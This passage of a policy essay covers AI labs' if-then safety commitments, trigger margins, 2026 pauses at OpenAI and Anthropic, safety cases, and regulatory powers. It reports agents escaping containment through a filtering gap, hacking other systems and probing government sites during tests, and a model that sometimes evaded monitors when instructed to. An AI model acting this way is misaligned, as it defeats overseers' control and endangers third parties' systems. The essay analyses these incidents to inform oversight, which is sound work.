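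This doubt applies mainly to model filters and DNA screening, which do nothing about natural outbreaks. Surveillance, masks, clean air and vaccines would have saved lives during Covid-19, so the case for them doesn't depend on AI. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for much the same reason. The best argument for introducing filters and screening before the evidence is settled is that they take time to set up. A government that waits until a trial shows large uplift could then need more than two years to put screening in place.

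The lead times below are rough estimates, except those for DNA screening and the vaccine goal.

| Protection | Lead time | Main gap | Helps against natural outbreaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on closed models | Months | Open-weight models | No |
| Stockpile of reusable respirators | 1 to 2 years | Too few in storage before a crisis | Yes |
| DNA screening for US federally funded research | About 29 months, to October 2027 | Private buyers and older benchtop machines | No |
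| Genetic surveillance for unknown pathogens | A few years | Most wastewater tests look only for known pathogens | Yes |
| DNA screening by more than 80% of suppliers | Target of 2030 | No binding law for all suppliers in the US, UK or EU | No |
| Vaccines within 100 days | Years of preparation, then 100 days to authorisation | Slow rollout, especially in poor countries | Yes |
| Clean air in most public buildings | A decade or more | Older buildings with poor ventilation | Yes |

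## What developers and governments need to decide in advance

Adding filters to a closed model takes months, and the US rules on DNA screening will have taken more than two years. Such work has to start before the danger is certain. An if-then commitment specifies in advance what will trigger it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes AI companies' safety policies as nested commitments of this kind, under which a company must apply particular safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold.

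A complete commitment specifies a capability, a trigger people can recognise when it happens, the protection that must follow, and who must decide. OpenAI wrote a small but nearly complete one in August 2026 to control models with dangerous hacking skills during its own research. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

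The default makes this rule useful. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, because doubt alone is enough to require a pause.

OpenAI's older commitment for Critical models was less complete. It specified the capability and the decision-makers, but when Astra approached the threshold, OpenAI still hadn't specified most of what it would do if a model reached it.

### How the trigger can fail

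Two careful testers can reach different answers when a threshold is vague, as OpenAI and Irregular may have done over what counts as a "hardened" target. More precise wording helps, but it cannot fix a test that no longer gives a clear answer. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

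In February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible", Zhang reports.

If that happens, a company that acts whenever it "cannot rule out" a danger will have to act for every new model. This rule is reasonable for cheap protections such as monitoring, which can become permanent, but it is a poor trigger for a long pause because the company would never have grounds to resume.

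A trigger can also apply at the wrong stage. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and the company had rated none Critical when the Hugging Face incident occurred in July. The incident happened during testing, when the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented it.

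### How much margin a trigger needs

A company that starts building safeguards on the day a model crosses a threshold will have a dangerous model and no protection until the work is done. Even a company that prepares earlier can be caught out between tests, because a model just below the line in one round may be well past it by the next. The trigger has to sit far enough below the danger level to cover both delays:

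trigger = danger level / 2^((months between tests + months to build safeguards) / doubling time)

Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the safeguards take two months to build.

| Time between tests | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 31 hours | 26 hours |
| 3 months | 26 hours | 19 hours |
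| 6 months | 20 hours | 12 hours |

These figures assume the tests are accurate, but tests often underestimate what a model can do. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex five times as many tokens, the model's measured horizon rose 3.4-fold. To allow for an error that large under the faster pace of growth, a company that tests every three months would have to lower its trigger from 19 hours to less than six.

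If the tests turn out to have been accurate, the wide margin will have led the company to act about 13 months before the model reached the danger level. More frequent testing narrows the margin, provided that the tests are hard enough. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so testers have to start on the next test before models pass the current one.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best-documented test of an if-then commitment so far. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent (OpenAI). The company also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*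 (2026).

Astra came out 27 days later. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, it refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The early trigger gave OpenAI 25 days to prepare before it confirmed the Critical rating on September 1.

But some of the most disruptive steps followed an accident rather than a test result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut off research models that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored the work in stages. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools.

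| When (2026) | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| From July | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and a larger run until August 28 | The Hugging Face incident and, later, evidence about Astra |
| August 7 to September 3 | OpenAI: Astra's release and parts of its development | A possible Critical rating |
| About September 25 to October 1 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had reached the internet on September 20 |
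| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A decision to require better security and alignment |

The September pause followed an incident in one training run on September 20. An agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and several days later it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It said work would resume only after it confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps.

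### Safety cases and a way to stop

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. On September 28, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

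OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Writing down the assumption did not prevent the escape, but it made clear what had failed and what OpenAI had to show before restarting.

The assumption about monitoring may become harder to defend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This is not evidence that Astra tries to escape, since it was less likely than Sol to break security rules in ordinary tests. But a monitor that worked on one model may work less well on the next, so a safety case that relies on monitoring has to be redone for each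 new model.

Adding layers of protection helps less if the same skill defeats them all. Suppose containment and monitoring each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If whatever gets a model past the first layer also gets it past the second, both could fail together once in 100.

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if it breaks down, which is a sensible default. But reaching that decision can take much longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to clear it. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the shutdown would take about 1% of the total time.

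Automatic triggers can remove much of that wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

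### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

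Anthropic delayed without an accident prompting it, which is better than acting only after something goes wrong. But it had not published what would trigger a delay. It decided that it needed a higher standard than its existing one, and outsiders could not predict that decision and cannot easily check when the company has met the standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made the same complaint about an earlier Anthropic slowdown, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

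The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called the essay a step in the right direction, but not far enough (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, other companies keep training, and better post-training can improve existing models.

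The estimate measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well protected the world is by then. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model even if the model's arrival date barely changes. The estimate also covers the training delay but not Anthropic's hold on general releases, which affects who can use a capability more than when it first exists. And it leaves out any effect on other companies, which might copy Anthropic's caution or use the time to overtake it.

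A shorter wait could matter more if it applied to every model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of making companies wait before using each new AI model for AI research. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Research would slow only modestly because companies would continue it with the previous model, which would be nearly as good.

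The figures of 37 days and two to three days are not directly comparable because they refer to different measures and end points. Still, the total delay was more than twice as long as a single wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model. Both results depend heavily on assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody has measured well.

### When rivals keep going

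*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's observation that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would erase half of a three-month lead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer a slower race, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

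Checking that requires something outsiders can measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and let independent auditors verify the figures. Each company would then limit the share it uses to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI research rapidly improving AI) by a year. Companies could use the freed computing power to serve customers or do safety research, so they would lose less than if they left chips idle.

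OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a different approach, in which developers keep to common limits on perplexity and other quantities until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen and colleagues think this would be useful but worse than some alternatives. Companies could get around a perplexity limit, for instance by building a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would be high enough to comply. The limit would also miss progress made after pretraining.

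Karpf's more basic objection, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is that companies should not set the pace themselves. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Even if the call was sincere, a common pace could protect the leader's position. This is a strong argument for a public authority to set the rules and check compliance, but it is not a reason for companies to wait until one does.

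National rules would cover only part of the problem. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. A country that has learned to verify its own companies' compliance with limits would have something concrete to offer in negotiations.

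### Who can test, who must be warned and who can restrict

Britain's AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it depends on developers for access to closed models and has no power to block a release. CAISI, its US counterpart, has likewise tested closed models mainly by agreement with the companies. Both can test an open-weight model without permission, but only after its release, when nobody can recall it.

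The EU has the widest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Companies must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the law's threshold for training computation, or after they learn that it will.

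That threshold differs from the triggers companies set for themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under EU law, uses legal thresholds for computation, while its Preparedness Framework does not. A computation threshold is easy to check in advance but only loosely related to danger, because a small model trained well in hacking can be riskier than a larger one without that training.

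The Commission may soon use its powers in a serious case for the first time. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after the companies' agents had hacked other systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, EU law, like OpenAI's framework in July, protects the public better from released models than from models in development.

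California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents and is due to take effect in January 2027.

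The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, it counts only in narrower circumstances, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the most informative warnings could fall outside that definition. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The agents appear to have obtained only public information, but federal agencies would still have benefited from hearing sooner.

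| Authority | Testing before release | Duty to warn it | Power to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK's AISI | With the developer's agreement | No general legal duty | None |
| US CAISI | Mainly with the developer's agreement | No general legal duty | None of its own |
| European Commission | Can evaluate models covered by EU law, but its reach into research is disputed | Models above the computation threshold and serious incidents | Can restrict access to the EU market |
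| California | None required | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours | Fines, but no approval before release |
| New York, from 2027 | None required | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Fines, but no approval before release |

### What happened in June

The US government can restrict a model even without a law written for that purpose. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, although the limits Particle reported applied only to foreign use. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models everywhere because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

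The order showed that a government can force a major change within a short time, although it did not permanently stop the company from releasing frontier models, since Fable 5.2 came out in November. It is much less clear what would make Washington do so again. No published threshold tied the order to a test result or specified what would lift it, so companies and allied governments cannot prepare for the trigger.

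Open-weight models are harder to restrict. A withdrawal order works on a closed model because its developer can switch it off. For an open-weight model, the authority would have to decide before the parameters were released, so it would need a wider margin and earlier access for testers. Zhang notes that official bodies in the UK and US recognise limits on open-weight releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but have no clear process for deciding when to impose them.

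### Emergency plans and international alerts

In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran the federal government's first exercise with industry on an AI security incident, a four-hour session with more than 50 specialists. An exercise now could start from a more likely and more difficult event, the release of an open-weight model that matches GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Officials could rehearse the first day, including who confirms what the model can do, who tells hospitals and water companies to disconnect vulnerable systems, and who is authorised to act if the release happens at a weekend.

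Developers need to rehearse too. OpenAI's halt system can stop a model within seconds, but only an exercise would show whether the person on duty feels free to use it, knowing that a mistaken halt would interrupt an expensive training run.

Developers and governments also need to share warnings across borders, because one developer's model can attack systems in many countries. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

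Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and Condon reports that the two presidents agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. President Trump added that the US would not be "putting on brakes". A hotline can still help without an agreement to slow down, because it could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But neither arrangement commits either country to act on a warning.

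### False alarms and late action

A simple calculation shows when it is worth acting on an uncertain warning:

chance of danger × share of harm prevented × size of harm > cost of acting

Suppose a pause costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $200 billion loss, which is within the range OpenAI counts as severe harm. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 1%, so pausing can be justified even if nearly 99 in 100 such pauses are false alarms. But a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss has a financial reason to wait until the chance reaches 10%. That difference is the main economic argument for binding rules.

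The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of false alarms. People may stop responding if most alarms come to nothing. Defenders as well as attackers lose tools. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate security work, and even tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Low triggers therefore seem better suited to protections that are inexpensive and easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring, and higher triggers to measures such as withdrawing a model that hospitals use.

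Binding rules written too early may also be wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. They suggest confidential reporting to governments on matters such as how companies use their computing power and how often AI systems subvert controls. These reports would give officials better evidence for later rules. A law that named particular tests would become outdated, because developers retire tests once models get near-perfect scores.

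A flexible commitment has a different weakness. The company that made it can change it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Making the commitment legally binding solves only part of the problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that new laws increasingly use companies' own frameworks to hold them to account, so a vague promise in a framework can become a vague legal duty.

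Governments are also slow, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If a legislature waits for proof that a capability is dangerous before it starts drafting a law, open-weight models will probably spread that capability before the law is finished.

Governments can combine the two approaches. Legislation can set the rules that should not change with each model: access for independent testers, deadlines for reporting incidents, a named official with power to act, and a default for when the company and the testers disagree. A technical agency can then update the tests and margins every few months. OpenAI supports something similar, with agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities grow. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, without weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much else in Amodei's essay but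 agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Such an agency would also need limits on its power. For example, an emergency restriction could expire after, say, 30 days unless the agency published its reasons and a court or legislature could review them. Officials could then act on weak early evidence without turning every false alarm into a lasting ban. They could withhold details that would help attackers, but they would still have to say what the developer must do to get the restriction lifted.
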